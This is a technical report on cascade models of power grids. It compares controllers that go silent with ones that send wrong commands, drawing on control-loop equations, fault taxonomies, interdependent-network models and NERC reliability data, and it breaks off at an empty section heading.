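# Misoperating versus silent controllers in cyber-physical cascade models

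## What is the difference between a silent controller and a misoperating one?

An electric power grid is a cyber-physical system made up of two networks. The physical network consists of generators, lines, transformers and customers, and the computer network consists of the sensors, communication links and computers that run the physical one. A controller is any part of the computer network that turns measurements into commands. It can be a small device in a substation that protects a single line, or a program in a control centre that controls the power stations of a whole region.

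A silent controller stops sensing or sending commands, while a misoperating one keeps acting but sends commands that are wrong for the true state of the system. Both can feed a cascade, a chain of failures in which each loss makes further losses more likely. Most published models of cascades in cyber-physical grids include only silent failures. The review *Cyber-physical cascading failure and resilience of power grid* (2023) reports that models commonly assume a power node fails as soon as the computer node attached to it fails. That assumption doesn't cover a misoperating controller, which is still running. The omission matters for AI coordinators, which are learned systems that send commands or target values (set-points) to many devices or to several infrastructures, because one such system can be wrong in many places at once.

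### How a grid stays in balance

Grids store only a little electricity, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The grid's frequency, nominally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America, rises when generation exceeds demand and drops when generation falls short. Large deviations can damage turbines. If the frequency falls very low, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid, an action called load shedding.

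Nobody can steer power once it is on the lines. It divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly how strongly each path resists the flow (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *August 14th Blackout*, 2004, background chapter). Each line also has a heating limit, because a conductor that carries too much current gets hot, stretches and sags, and can short-circuit if it gets too close to a tree.

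Suppose three identical lines carry 300 megawatts (MW) from a power station to a city, 100 on each, and each can safely carry 140. If one line drops out, the other two must carry 150 each. Unless someone cuts the flow quickly, one of those will fail as well, leaving the last line to carry all 300. Operators guard against this kind of cascade with the N-1 criterion, which means running the grid so that it would survive the loss of its most important single generator or line. In the example, the criterion would cap the flow at 280 MW, which two lines can carry safely. After a loss, the policy in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state that could survive the next one. The criterion concerns equipment that drops out, not a generator that stays connected and receives the wrong orders.

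Circuit breakers and protection relays do most of the controlling. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current of a short circuit, and a protection relay opens the breaker when its measurements indicate a fault. Relays act quickly, using local measurements. Control centres act more slowly, using measurements that their computers collect from across a region and their staff watch around the clock. They control the grid mainly by adjusting the output of generators.

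### One control loop, from measurement to actuator

Automatic generation control is the program a control centre uses to match its region's generation to demand. It is an example of how a control loop works and how it fails. The description and the first set of numbers below come from the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids.

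The loop starts with measurement. The control centre typically polls its data points every two to six seconds, and among them are the frequency and the power crossing the region's borders. From these the program calculates the area control error (ACE), the amount by which the region is failing to pull its weight. Leaving out small corrections for meter error and clock drift,

$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

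where $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled flows across the border (outflow counts as positive), $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequencies, and $B$ is a negative number that fixes how much the region must help when the frequency is off. Take a region with $B = -50$ MW per 0.1 hertz that has bought 300 MW, is receiving 310, and measures a frequency of 60.01 hertz. Its ACE is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so it should generate 5 MW more. The program sends a raise signal or a new set-point to a power station. There an actuator, the machinery that physically carries out a command, feeds the turbine harder. The next round of measurements picks up the result.

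If the program halts, it sends no new signals. If the generators hold their last set-points, the region stays 5 MW short, and the error changes with demand through the day. This failure develops slowly, and other controls still work. Each generator's governor, a local speed control much like the cruise control in a car, measures the frequency and responds within seconds without a signal from the control centre. Governors can stop a fall in frequency but cannot restore it to 60 hertz, so dispatchers have to do that manually.

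If the program instead keeps running, but its frequency meter reads 60.05 hertz when the true frequency is 60.01, the calculated ACE is −10 + 25 = +15 MW, and the program orders generation down in a region that is already short. It continues until the calculated ACE reaches zero, which happens when 325 MW are flowing in. If the real frequency has not moved, the true error by then is −20 MW, four times what it was. The halted program left the error roughly where it was, whereas the running program increases it at the speed of the control loop, through the same feedback that normally removes errors. An error of 20 MW would not trouble a large grid or be expected to cause a cascade.

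Both failures can originate at any stage of the loop. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, marks the possible faults on a diagram of a generic loop: feedback can be missing, inaccurate or late; the controller's internal model of the process can be incomplete or incorrect; the decision procedure can be flawed; the actuator can do something other than what was commanded; and a second controller can send conflicting commands. The type of fault at the input may differ from the type at the output. A controller may misoperate because a sensor has stopped reporting and it is still calculating with an old reading, while a cautious controller may switch itself off when it receives nonsensical readings. It therefore makes sense to classify the failure by the controller's output and treat the cause separately.

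Let $x$ be the true state of the system at some moment, and let $A(x)$ be the set of outputs that are acceptable in that state. This set often includes sending no command. A silent controller sends nothing, which does harm only once $x$ reaches a state where sending nothing is no longer acceptable. A misoperating controller sends a command outside $A(x)$. Because $x$ is the true state, a controller that follows its program perfectly but sends a command based on false data still misoperates if that command is outside $A(x)$.

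### Where the two definitions come from

Computer scientists have sorted failures along these lines for decades. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary of faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, an error is the bad internal state it produces, and a failure occurs when the service others receive goes wrong. One component's failure is then a fault for the next component.

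The mildest failure in most textbook lists is the crash, in which a machine works correctly until it halts. UNSW lecture notes on distributed systems divide crashes into fail-stop, which other machines can detect, and fail-silent, which they cannot. Silent failure, as defined above, covers both. Next is omission, in which some messages fail to arrive or to go out. The most severe is the Byzantine fault, in which a component may send any message, including false and conflicting ones. Wismüller, in *Distributed Systems*, places response failures between omission and Byzantine faults. In a response failure, the server replies, but the value is wrong or the server has taken a wrong path through its program. Whether machines only halt or can also give wrong output affects how many are needed. According to the lecture slides *Fault tolerance*, if up to k machines may halt, a group of k + 1 is enough,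 because at least one survives and no copy ever returns a wrong result. Arbitrary faults require a larger group.

A related distinction is between omission, roughly failing to send a message that should have been sent, and commission, sending one that should not have been. *The Fault Detection Problem*, a theoretical paper on distributed systems, shows that these are the only two classes of fault for which a general-purpose detection service can solve the problem. The result carries over imperfectly to misoperating controllers, because a commission fault in computing is normally a departure from the protocol. The generation program with the bad frequency meter followed its protocol, so an observer who checked its messages against its code and inputs would find them all in order.

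Safety engineering suits a grid better because it judges a command by its physical context. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in a design, centres on the unsafe control action, which Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the handbook illustrates with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The controller may not give the command (no braking on landing). It may give a harmful command (braking during take-off). It may give a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order (braking well after touchdown). Or it may stop a continuous command too soon or apply it for too long (releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed).

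Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete. The claim is plausible because a command is either absent or present, and a present command can be wrong only in what it orders, when it starts and how long it lasts. What it orders can be wrong because it is never safe in that context, is the wrong size or is in the wrong direction. They also insist that the context be the actual state of the aircraft. "Brakes during take-off" therefore describes an unsafe control action correctly, while "brakes because it believes the aircraft is landing" wrongly includes a cause.

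Grid engineers use "misoperation" differently from this report. NERC's *Standard PRC-004-5(i)* defines it as any failure of an element's protection to operate as intended, and lists six types: failure to trip (open the breaker), slow trip and unnecessary trip, each either during a fault or in some other condition. A relay that does nothing during a short circuit has therefore misoperated under NERC's definition, but is silent under this report's definitions. Anyone using industry figures on misoperations has to separate the types first.

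| Classification | Silent failure | Misoperation | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure models in computing | Crash (fail-stop or fail-silent); omission | Wrong response; the false or conflicting messages of a Byzantine fault | Timing failure |
| Omission and commission | Omission: a due message never goes out | Commission: a message goes out that a correct component would not send | Late message |
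| STPA's unsafe control actions | Command not given | Command given where it does harm; given too early or in the wrong order; lasting too long | Given too late; stopped too soon |
| NERC's relay categories | Failure to trip | Unnecessary trip | Slow trip |

### The label depends on where one looks

A relay that opens a breaker on a healthy line has misoperated because it gave a wrong command. The rest of the grid loses the line just as it would if a tree had taken it down, and the power it carried moves to the other lines in the same way.

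A silent component can also make a line's protection as a whole misoperate. Some protection schemes make a relay hold off for as long as it receives a blocking signal from the far end of the line. In one of NERC's examples, the transmitter sends no blocking signal during a fault on a different line because a switch is off, so the relay trips a line that has no fault. In other cases, a component fails but the protection as a whole does not misoperate. If a transformer's main relay doesn't respond to a fault but another part of the same transformer's protection clears it as it should, NERC records no misoperation.

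A model that can only delete lines can still reproduce a false trip accurately, provided that it deletes the right line at the right moment, but it cannot reproduce a wrong command that leaves the equipment in service. An example is a set-point that makes a generator send 200 MW towards lines without the spare capacity to carry it.

### Late, stale and partial commands

Some failures fall between silence and misoperation. Andreasson, in *Fault-Tolerant Systems*, treats an omission as a timing error with an infinite delay. A command that is two seconds late and one that never comes then differ only in the length of the delay, so a modeller has to decide how long a delay counts as silence.

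Engineers tend to judge a late action by its consequences. NERC counts a trip as slow only if the delay caused the protection of at least one other piece of equipment to operate. If two fast schemes on a line both fail but a slower one clears the fault before anything else trips, that is not a misoperation. Modellers often use a deadline instead. *Cyber-physical cascading failure and resilience of power grid* describes two models that treat a late command as no command. In one, an overloaded line trips if the data exchange takes longer than the relay's operating time. In the other, a control centre whose messages are too slow loses control of a node with a certain probability.

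A controller whose command arrives late can reasonably be treated as silent if the command does nothing on arrival, but not if it takes effect. An order to raise output may be right for a shortage at noon and harmful five minutes later, once the shortage has become a surplus. Such a controller is silent until the order arrives and misoperates from then on. Staleness is a matter of degree, since with polling every few seconds every command is based on slightly old data, which NERC considers good enough for balancing. A crash can also leave a stale command in effect. If a battery's controller crashes while the battery is discharging at full power, and the battery holds its last order, the discharge goes on too long even though the controller is silent. This is one of the types of unsafe control action in STPA.

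A silent link can also turn a sound plan into a harmful one when only part of a command arrives. Suppose a control centre relieves a crowded line by ordering one power station to reduce its output by 100 MW and another to increase its output by the same amount, but only the first order arrives. The first station obeys, the second receives nothing, and the grid is left 100 MW short. Anyone who looked only at the link would record a lost message and miss the shortfall it caused.

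### Is silence always the milder failure?

For protection relays, failing to act looks worse, case by case, than acting wrongly, though the generation-control example might suggest the opposite. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), from the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, counts 53 misoperations in NERC's wide sense among 1,223 relay operations in the last quarter of 2025. Six were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. WECC rates these as more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system for longer and relays further away have to clear it. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from another of NERC's regional bodies, highlights a 2024 failure to disconnect a generator during a fault. It had a risk score of 0.94, where the aim is an average below 0.6. Unnecessary trips, however, are by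 far the most common category in the national data, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*.

These scores rate risk from factors such as voltage, failure type and the equipment involved, and do not measure how many customers lost power. Still, the ranking makes sense given what a relay is for. A relay correctly does nothing nearly all the time, and the grid needs it to act for a fraction of a second in an emergency, so a relay that is silent then has failed at its whole job. When a program that adjusts generators every few seconds stops, governors and dispatchers can cover for it, but there is much less to restrain it when it misoperates.

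In a 2011 letter quoted in the NERC standard, the organisation's president wrote that nearly all major system failures, except perhaps those due to severe weather, involve misoperations of relays or automatic controls. He meant both operating when not needed and failing to operate when needed, so general statements like this can't be used to compare misoperating controllers with silent ones. A fair comparison has to take the same controller, in the same grid at the same moment, and count the customers who lose power when it goes silent and when it gives a wrong command. How much larger is the loss from the wrong command, and under what conditions?

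## What do standard cascade models assume a failed controller does?

Most cascade models can't compare misoperating controllers with silent ones, because their failed controllers only go silent. In some models the equipment fails along with its controller, and in others it keeps running unsupervised. This assumption can determine whether a communication network appears to protect a grid or endanger it.

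### Two networks that fail together

Most later work starts from a model that Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) set out in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010. Interdependent networks are two or more networks in which nodes of one need nodes of another in order to work. Here network A consists of power stations and network B of the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer for its control, and that computer needs the same station for its electricity. Within each network the links are random. The cascade runs as follows:

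1. Remove a random fraction 1 − p of the stations, with all their links, and the computers that depend on them.
2. Network A has now broken into pieces. Keep only its giant component, which is the largest connected part, and remove every other station along with its computer.
3. These losses break network B into pieces. Keep only its giant component, and remove every other computer along with its station.
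4. Go back to network A and repeat until nothing more breaks off.

Let k be the mean degree, the average number of links per node within a network, and let P be the fraction of all nodes still working at the end. For two large networks whose links join random pairs of nodes, the result fits on one line, in the form given in *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (2010):

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2$$

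A node survives if it escapes the initial removal, which it does with probability p, and has at least one link to the surviving component in each network. It has kP such links per network on average, so the chance of having none is $e^{-kP}$ and the chance of having at least one is $1 - e^{-kP}$. This last factor is squared because the node must be connected among both the stations and the computers. For a single network, it is not squared.

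Writing u for kP and rearranging gives

$$kp = \frac{u}{(1 - e^{-u})^2}$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at u = 1.2564. If p is less than 2.4554/k, the only solution is P = 0, and both networks fail completely. The percolation threshold, the surviving fraction of nodes below which the giant component vanishes, is therefore p = 2.4554/k. At the threshold, a substantial fraction of the nodes, 1.2564/k, still works, but losing slightly more nodes makes the whole system fail. For a single network, the right-hand side has no square and falls smoothly towards 1 as u approaches zero, so the giant component shrinks gradually and disappears at p = 1/k.

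With k = 4, the pair collapses if more than 38.6% of nodes are initially removed, whereas a single network collapses only after 75% are removed. If 30% are removed, fragmentation of the power network reduces the working fraction from 70% to 64.7%. In a single network, the failures would end there. In the pair, fragmentation of the computer network then reduces the working fraction to 58.5%, the next two rounds reduce it to 56.7% and 56.1%, and it settles at 55.8%. If 40% are removed, 52.7% of the nodes in a single network would still work, but none in the pair would.

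A single network with a few large hubs, the nodes with very many links, withstands random failures well, but interdependence reverses this result. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a broader spread of degrees (links per node) made an interdependent pair more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. Partial coupling makes the collapse less abrupt. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, review simulations in which the collapse is sudden when 80% of nodes depend on the other network but gradual when only 10% do. They give emergency power for some of the servers as an example of how a real system could reduce its coupling.

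The review illustrates the mechanism with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. In its illustration, one power station fails and four servers lose their supply, three more servers drop out because they are cut off from the rest, and the stations attached to those servers then shut down. The illustration assumes that each server is connected to the nearest station. Communication failures did hamper the restoration of power in Italy, but this prolonged the blackout rather than spreading it.

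This model represents control only as a requirement that each station have a working computer. The computers send no orders, the stations have no output to adjust, and no power flows along the links. A failed computer is silent, and its station is removed at once. Under the equation, a node can damage only nodes that depend on it or lose their connection through it, so modeling wrong commands would require an additional term.

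### The Polish grid with a control centre

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) asked whether coupling is still harmful when the grid obeys the physics of power flow and the communication network does something useful. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers, which gives a mean degree of 2.42. This is just below the 2.4554 that two purely random networks need to form a working pair, even with nothing removed. But a real grid is designed to be connected, and its communication links tend to follow its power lines.

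The simulation computes flows with DC power flow, a linear approximation of how power divides among the lines of a grid. (The grid itself runs on alternating current.) The flow from node i to node j is

$$F_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

where $\theta$ is the voltage angle at each node and $x_{ij}$ measures how strongly the line opposes the flow. Because all the angles depend on one another, the loss of one line changes flows across the grid, and the next overload may be hundreds of miles away. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, damage travels only along links.

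Each run begins with the failure of a random 5% of the nodes, about 119. If the grid splits into islands, generators in each island adjust their output by up to 5% of their rating. If that is not enough, the model sheds load or trips generators. A control centre then tries to relieve any overloaded lines. Next, the model disconnects the most overloaded element, as a relay would, and the sequence repeats until no overload remains or 30 simulated minutes have passed.

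The control centre works through a communication network that copies the layout of the grid, with 10% of its links rewired at random. Once every simulated minute, it collects measurements from the nodes it can reach and computes the cheapest set of reductions in load and generation. The quantity it minimises is

$$\text{load shed} + 100 \times \text{overload remaining on the lines}$$

The control centre can send commands only to nodes it can reach. The coupling, q, is the probability that a power node is linked to the communication network. At q = 0 the grid has only its local automatic controls, and at q = 1 the control centre can start out with access to every node. For each value of q, Korkali and colleagues ran 1,000 random initial failures and counted how often the grid still served at least half of its original demand.

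They ran this experiment with three variants of the link between the two networks:

- **Ideal.** Communication nodes have such good batteries that they never fail. The grid becomes steadily more robust as q increases.
- **Intermediate.** A communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local load that has been lost, so a node that has lost half of its load has a 50% chance of losing its communications. The power equipment keeps running on local controls. The grid is less robust than in the Ideal variant, but still improves steadily as q increases.
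- **Vulnerable.** When a communication node fails, the generators and customers at the power node linked to it disconnect immediately. The grid becomes steadily less robust as q increases.

At q = 0 the three variants are identical because there are no links. Each added link gives the control centre another place to relieve an overload. If a link fails in the Intermediate variant, the power node behaves as if it had never had one, so the grid loses a benefit but suffers no new damage. In the Vulnerable variant, a failed link removes the node's generation and demand from the grid, which cannot happen to a node without a link. That loss can unbalance the island, force more load shedding and cause more communication nodes to fail, which disconnects more power equipment.

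Korkali and colleagues also ran the model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the Polish network and found that coupling was harmful for every size of initial failure. They then compared full coupling with none on four artificial layouts, including a square lattice and a network with large hubs. Coupling made every layout more fragile in the purely topological model (one that tracks connections but not flows) and more robust in the Intermediate variant, so the reversal doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the Polish grid. Korkali and colleagues regard the Vulnerable variant as extreme because engineers design grids so that a communication failure does not disconnect power equipment.

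A failed controller gives no orders in any of the three variants. The Vulnerable variant could represent a false order to disconnect, but not a generator that stays connected at the wrong output. The control centre receives true measurements and can only order reductions. It disregards a line's limits when neither end of the line is reporting, so in principle one of its orders could overload that line. That would be a misoperation, but it would be a by-product of lost data rather than a failure the experiment varies.

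Changing the rule for a node that has lost its communications was enough to reverse the conclusion about coupling. The favourable results also assume that a control centre which can still reach the grid always sends correct orders, so adding links brings correct orders to more places. If the orders were wrong, the same links would carry them, and at q = 1 they could reach every node.

### What other models do when control is lost

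Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, use DC power flow but let a power node fail as soon as it loses its communication node. They chose this rule because they are modelling a grid already under stress. A generator without central control can respond to small changes in frequency, but its own protection will disconnect it if the imbalance is large, and lines at a substation that nobody can operate remotely will overload and trip. This argument is reasonable for generators, but for substations it partly counts the same stress twice, because the model already removes overloaded lines. The paper also notes that the rule could be made probabilistic.

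They tried a simple policy of shedding load to keep every line within its limits. It could not save the grid from any initial failure larger than 10% of the network, because the shed load included the supply to communication nodes, and under the rule the generators left without control then failed too. A better policy identified the nodes certain to be lost and kept the remaining communication nodes powered, which came close to the best achievable result in many scenarios.

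*Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues, 2015) presents the HINT model, which adds more ways for a power node to lose control. A power node fails if it loses all its control centres, all the relay nodes (communication nodes that only pass on data) that connect it to them, or every path to them. It also fails if it has no path to a working generator. On artificial networks of 1,000 nodes each, an initial failure of 2.5% of nodes could black out both networks. Networks based on Minnesota's real grid and fibre-optic cables were more robust, because each node depended on a nearby one and failures tended to stay local.

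Sturaro and colleagues conclude that earlier models, including that of Buldyrev and colleagues, severely underestimate cascades. Korkali and colleagues criticise the Buldyrev model for overlooking the benefits of coupling. Much of the difference comes from the equipment rule. In one HINT example, the loss of a distribution substation cuts power to a relay node, and a transmission substation that communicates through that node then fails. This isolates a generator, and the cascade continues. Under the Intermediate rule, the transmission substation would keep passing power unsupervised, and the chain would end with a lost data link. HINT represents how control is lost more realistically than its predecessors, but not what happens afterwards. It also omits generators' capacity limits, so a single surviving generator can in effect supply everyone connected to it.

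*Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang and Yağan, 2018) keeps the giant component rule for the computer network but gives each power node a load and a capacity. When a power node fails, its load is split equally among all surviving power nodes, which roughly approximates the long-range effects of real power flows. The one-to-one rule remains, so the failure of either partner causes the other to fail, and the system still collapses suddenly. For a fixed total capacity and a given computer network, the system is more robust when every power node has the same spare capacity than when spare capacity is proportional to load. This result helps in deciding where to put reserves, but it does not cover controllers that could misuse them.

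In *Robustness of interdependent power grid and communication networks to cascading failures*, Ghasemi and de Meer compare two rules for a bus (a node where lines, generators and customers connect) that loses contact with the control centre. Under what they call strong dependency, the bus drops off the grid, while under weak dependency it stays on as a fixed load or a fixed generator. They tested both rules on a standard 118-bus grid, with half of the buses linked and 5% of the lines removed at random. When the control centre simply minimised the load it shed, an average of 35% of demand went unserved under strong dependency and 30% under weak dependency.

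More coupling always helped under weak dependency, but under strong dependency it helped only up to a point and then stopped helping or became harmful, especially when the communication network had little spare capacity. Weak dependency is also the closest any of these models comes to a stale command, since the equipment holds an output that may no longer suit the grid. Frozen equipment limits what the control centre can do, and if the centre can't balance an island around it, the whole island fails. Even so, leaving the equipment on did less damage on average than disconnecting it.

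Gharebaghi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, in *Dynamic Modeling and Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, also model when communication nodes fail. In their main settings, a node runs on a battery for ten seconds after its bus loses power completely, or for a little over two minutes if half of the load remains. A failed node does not disconnect its bus, but it may prevent the control centre from acting on that part of the grid.

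This makes it possible to measure the effect of silence. In 500 random cases on the Polish grid, each starting with three failed nodes, central control with communications that never failed reduced the average loss of demand by 7.7 percentage points. When batteries could run out, the reduction was 1.3 points with a well-connected communication network and 0.7 points with the sparsest one. Silent communication nodes therefore removed most of the benefit of control, even though they switched nothing off themselves.

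In Gharebaghi and colleagues' model, the controller acts only on islands it can fully observe and control. They expected that orders based on partial knowledge, or only partly carried out, would do harm, so they made the controller stay silent where it might otherwise misoperate. They leave relay misoperation to future work.

| Model | Power node after control is lost | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
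| Buldyrev and colleagues | Removed | Harmful |
| Parandehgheibi and colleagues | Removed | Harmful (compared with an isolated grid) |
| Sturaro and colleagues | Removed | Not varied |
| Zhang and Yağan | Removed; its load moves to the others | Not varied |
| Korkali and colleagues, Vulnerable | Generators and customers disconnected | Harmful |
| Ghasemi and de Meer, strong | Disconnected | Helpful up to a point |
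| Korkali and colleagues, Intermediate | Keeps running on local controls | Helpful |
| Ghasemi and de Meer, weak | Stays on at a fixed level | Helpful |
| Gharebaghi and colleagues | Keeps running on local controls | Not varied, but a better-connected communication network helps |

### Have recent models changed the assumption?

Network physics still generally uses the original rule that a node fails whenever its partner does. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Shnerb, 2025) applies it to cascades at the tipping point, where each failed node brings down one other on average. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) describes a version in which a node can only go from working to failed. The review *Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that experimenters have reproduced the abrupt collapse in coupled layers of superconducting material.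 This is good evidence for the mathematics of interdependence, but the layers contain no controllers, so it is not evidence about whether a substation stops working when its data link does.

Some engineering models now allow a state between working and failed. *A New Model to Analyze Power and Communication System Intra-and-Inter Dependencies* (2020) introduced a third state, reduced operation, and tested it by simulating the loss of one substation in a 14-bus grid. Under the older two-state rules, two pieces of communication equipment failed completely when one of their data sources stopped sending data, and the control centre then lost data from either two or four buses, depending on the case. With the third state, the same equipment kept operating at a reduced level with the data it still had, and the cascade stopped there.

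Two studies from 2026 use a three-state model in which a component is failed (0), degraded (1) or fully operational (2). *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) applies it to weather-related outages on a 118-bus grid, and *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) adopts it partly because purely topological assumptions can mislead. The states describe how much a component is doing but not whether it is doing it correctly, so a controller running at full capacity would count as a 2 even if it sent wrong set-points to every generator in its region. Other models, including one that Wang and colleagues published in 2016, do allow a controller to send wrong orders.

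## Why can a wrong command start a cascade when silence usually cannot?

A misoperating controller can start a cascade because its command can cause the first failure, at any moment and on a healthy grid. A silent controller fails to respond to disturbances, so the grid usually keeps running until something else goes wrong, such as a line failing, and the controller is often back before then. This explains much of the difference between the two kinds of failure, but there are exceptions, and in some of them silence is more dangerous.

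### Two lines to a town

In this hypothetical example, two identical parallel lines supply a town that uses 120 MW. Each line carries 60 MW and can safely carry up to 100 MW. A controller monitors both lines and can disconnect some of the town's customers.

If one line fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW. A working controller sheds 20 MW of load, which brings the remaining line back to its limit. If the controller is silent, nothing relieves the overload, the second line trips, and the town loses all 120 MW, which is 100 MW more than with a working controller.

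The town suffers that extra loss only if a line fails during the silence. Suppose each of the two lines fails once a year on average, and the controller is silent for one day. The chance of a failure on that day is 2/365, or about 0.55%. Averaged over many such days, the expected extra loss is 0.55% of 100 MW, or about 0.55 MW.

If the controller misoperates by opening the breaker of a healthy line and then sheds no load to correct the overload, the other line takes on 120 MW and trips, and the town loses 120 MW almost at once. That is about 220 times the expected loss from a day when the controller is silent. In both cases the worst outcome is a town without power, but it is much more likely after the wrong command.

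The example assumes a town that depends on its controller. If the town used only 100 MW, either line could supply it alone, as the N-1 criterion requires. The town would then keep its power if one line failed while the controller was silent, or if the controller wrongly opened one healthy line. The N-1 criterion therefore protects against a wrong command that has the same effect as losing a single line. The controller would have to open both lines to black out the town.

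### Disturbance rate, duration and loss

The same comparison works for any controller. Let $\lambda$ be the number of disturbances per year that need a response from the controller, $T$ the length of the silence in years, and $\Delta$ the extra loss per disturbance when the response is missing. For a misoperating controller, let $q$ be the chance that a harmful command gets through and $L$ the loss it causes. The expected extra harm is then

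$$H_{\text{silent}} = \lambda\,T\,\Delta, \qquad H_{\text{wrong}} = q\,L$$

In the example, $\lambda$ = 2, $T$ = 1/365, $\Delta$ = 100 MW and $L$ = 120 MW. The ratio of 220 also assumes that $q$ = 1, meaning that the harmful command is certain to get through. In practice many wrong commands are harmless, and checks on commands can stop some of the others. If only one misoperation in 220 ended with a line opening, the two failures would do equal harm on average. If crews repaired the lines after each failure, the controller would have to stay silent for about 219 days to do the town as much harm as one false opening.

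The formula for silence is easy to misuse because disturbances and silences often have the same cause, such as a storm, which can bring down communication links and power lines together. If the storm that silences the town's controller also has a 10% chance of taking out one of the two lines, the expected extra loss is 10 MW, and the ratio drops from 220 to about 12.

Ordinary changes can count as disturbances too. Suppose the town's demand rises to 210 MW every evening, which puts 105 MW on each line. A working controller sheds 10 MW, but with a silent one both lines eventually trip and the town loses all 210 MW. If the controller is silent for a full day, the town will almost certainly lose an extra 200 MW, more than the 120 MW it would lose from a false opening earlier in the day. The argument that silence is mild therefore applies to controllers that the grid seldom needs, or to silences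 that end before it needs them.

The ratio falls to about 1 if a line has already failed. Suppose the controller breaks down just after the line fails, before it has shed any load. The town loses 120 MW whether the controller goes silent and the overloaded line trips, or the controller wrongly opens that line slightly sooner. A working controller would have shed 20 MW, so either malfunction adds 100 MW to the loss. The same reasoning supports WECC's ranking of relay failures, since a relay that does nothing during a fault is silent after the disturbance has begun.

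### What happened when control centres went silent

North American control centres monitor and control their part of the grid with software called an energy management system (EMS), which fails fairly often. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 88 reported outages in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) also reports no such losses from the 42 outages in 2024, even though 27 of them involved a complete loss of monitoring or control.

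The outages were harmless and short, averaging 77 minutes over 2020–2024. The town in the example would lose an expected 0.03 MW from a silence of that length. The record is good evidence that brief silence rarely matters, but it can't rule out a rare disaster. Even if 1% of such outages led to a serious loss, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none in the four years' 262 outages.

Misoperating relays appear much more often in the record of serious events. Of the 60 transmission events in 2024 that met the criteria for NERC's event analysis, 34 involved misoperations. NERC's definition also covers relays that failed to act, and a misoperation that was part of an event did not necessarily start it. ReliabilityFirst's concern is that a misoperation can make an event significantly worse, which fits relays that act wrongly while a disturbance is already under way.

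Most misoperations also do little damage. Utilities reported 1,085 of them in 2024, about 32 for every event that involved a misoperation, so $q$ is probably well below 1 for a typical relay. Relays and control centres do different jobs, so these figures don't show how much worse either would be if it failed in the other way.

### Losing communications in an emergency

Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano (2015) argue in *Modeling the Impact of Communication Loss on the Power Grid* that losing communications during normal operation is unlikely to cause significant power failures, because local controllers can stabilise the grid. After a large disturbance, local control may not be enough, and a control centre has to coordinate the response, which they call emergency control.

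The simulations use a model of the Italian grid with 310 buses, 113 generating units and 97 loads. Each run begins when some generators fail and part of the grid loses contact with the control centre. The control centre then looks for the set of orders that keeps the most load supplied without breaching the limits on frequency and line flows. It can reduce generation, shed load and open lines, but only where it still has contact. In a cut-off area, governors and relays work alone, and the control centre can only isolate the whole area by opening the lines at its border.

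In one scenario with ten failed power nodes, the control centre had to shed 6% of the load with full communications and 23% when part of the grid was silent. On average, the grid served almost as much load as with full communications when governors could stabilise all the cut-off areas, but much less when at least one area was unstable. For the same number of cut-off nodes, the loss was greater when they formed large connected clusters than when scattered. It also grew with the number of generators that had failed at the start.

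These results are evidence against the 2014 model by Parandehgheibi and colleagues, which removes every power node that loses its controller. The later model first checks whether local control is sufficient, so a node that loses contact may keep running, as in Korkali and colleagues' Intermediate variant.

Every simulation starts with failed generators, so $\Delta$ measures the harm from silence only after a disturbance. The simulations don't test the claim about normal operation, and NERC's record of harmless outages is better evidence for it. The model also assumes that communications have no delay and calculates only the state in which the grid settles. These simplifications make a control centre with full contact look more effective than it would be, so the model may exaggerate the harm from silence.

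The study also compared two settings for equipment in a cut-off area. In one, generators and loads stay at their last values, apart from governor adjustments, and in the other they all drop to zero. Holding the last values served more load in most cases, by an average of 7% of the initial load. Dropping to zero did better in some cases, by an average of 8%, and these cases became more common as more nodes failed or lost contact.

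Dropping an area's generation and load to zero can work better than holding them at their old values, which may no longer balance after a large disturbance. If they don't balance, the control centre has to isolate the area, and the rest of the grid can no longer send power through it. With the area's generators and loads off, its lines and buses can stay connected and carry power elsewhere.

### Processes that are unstable without feedback

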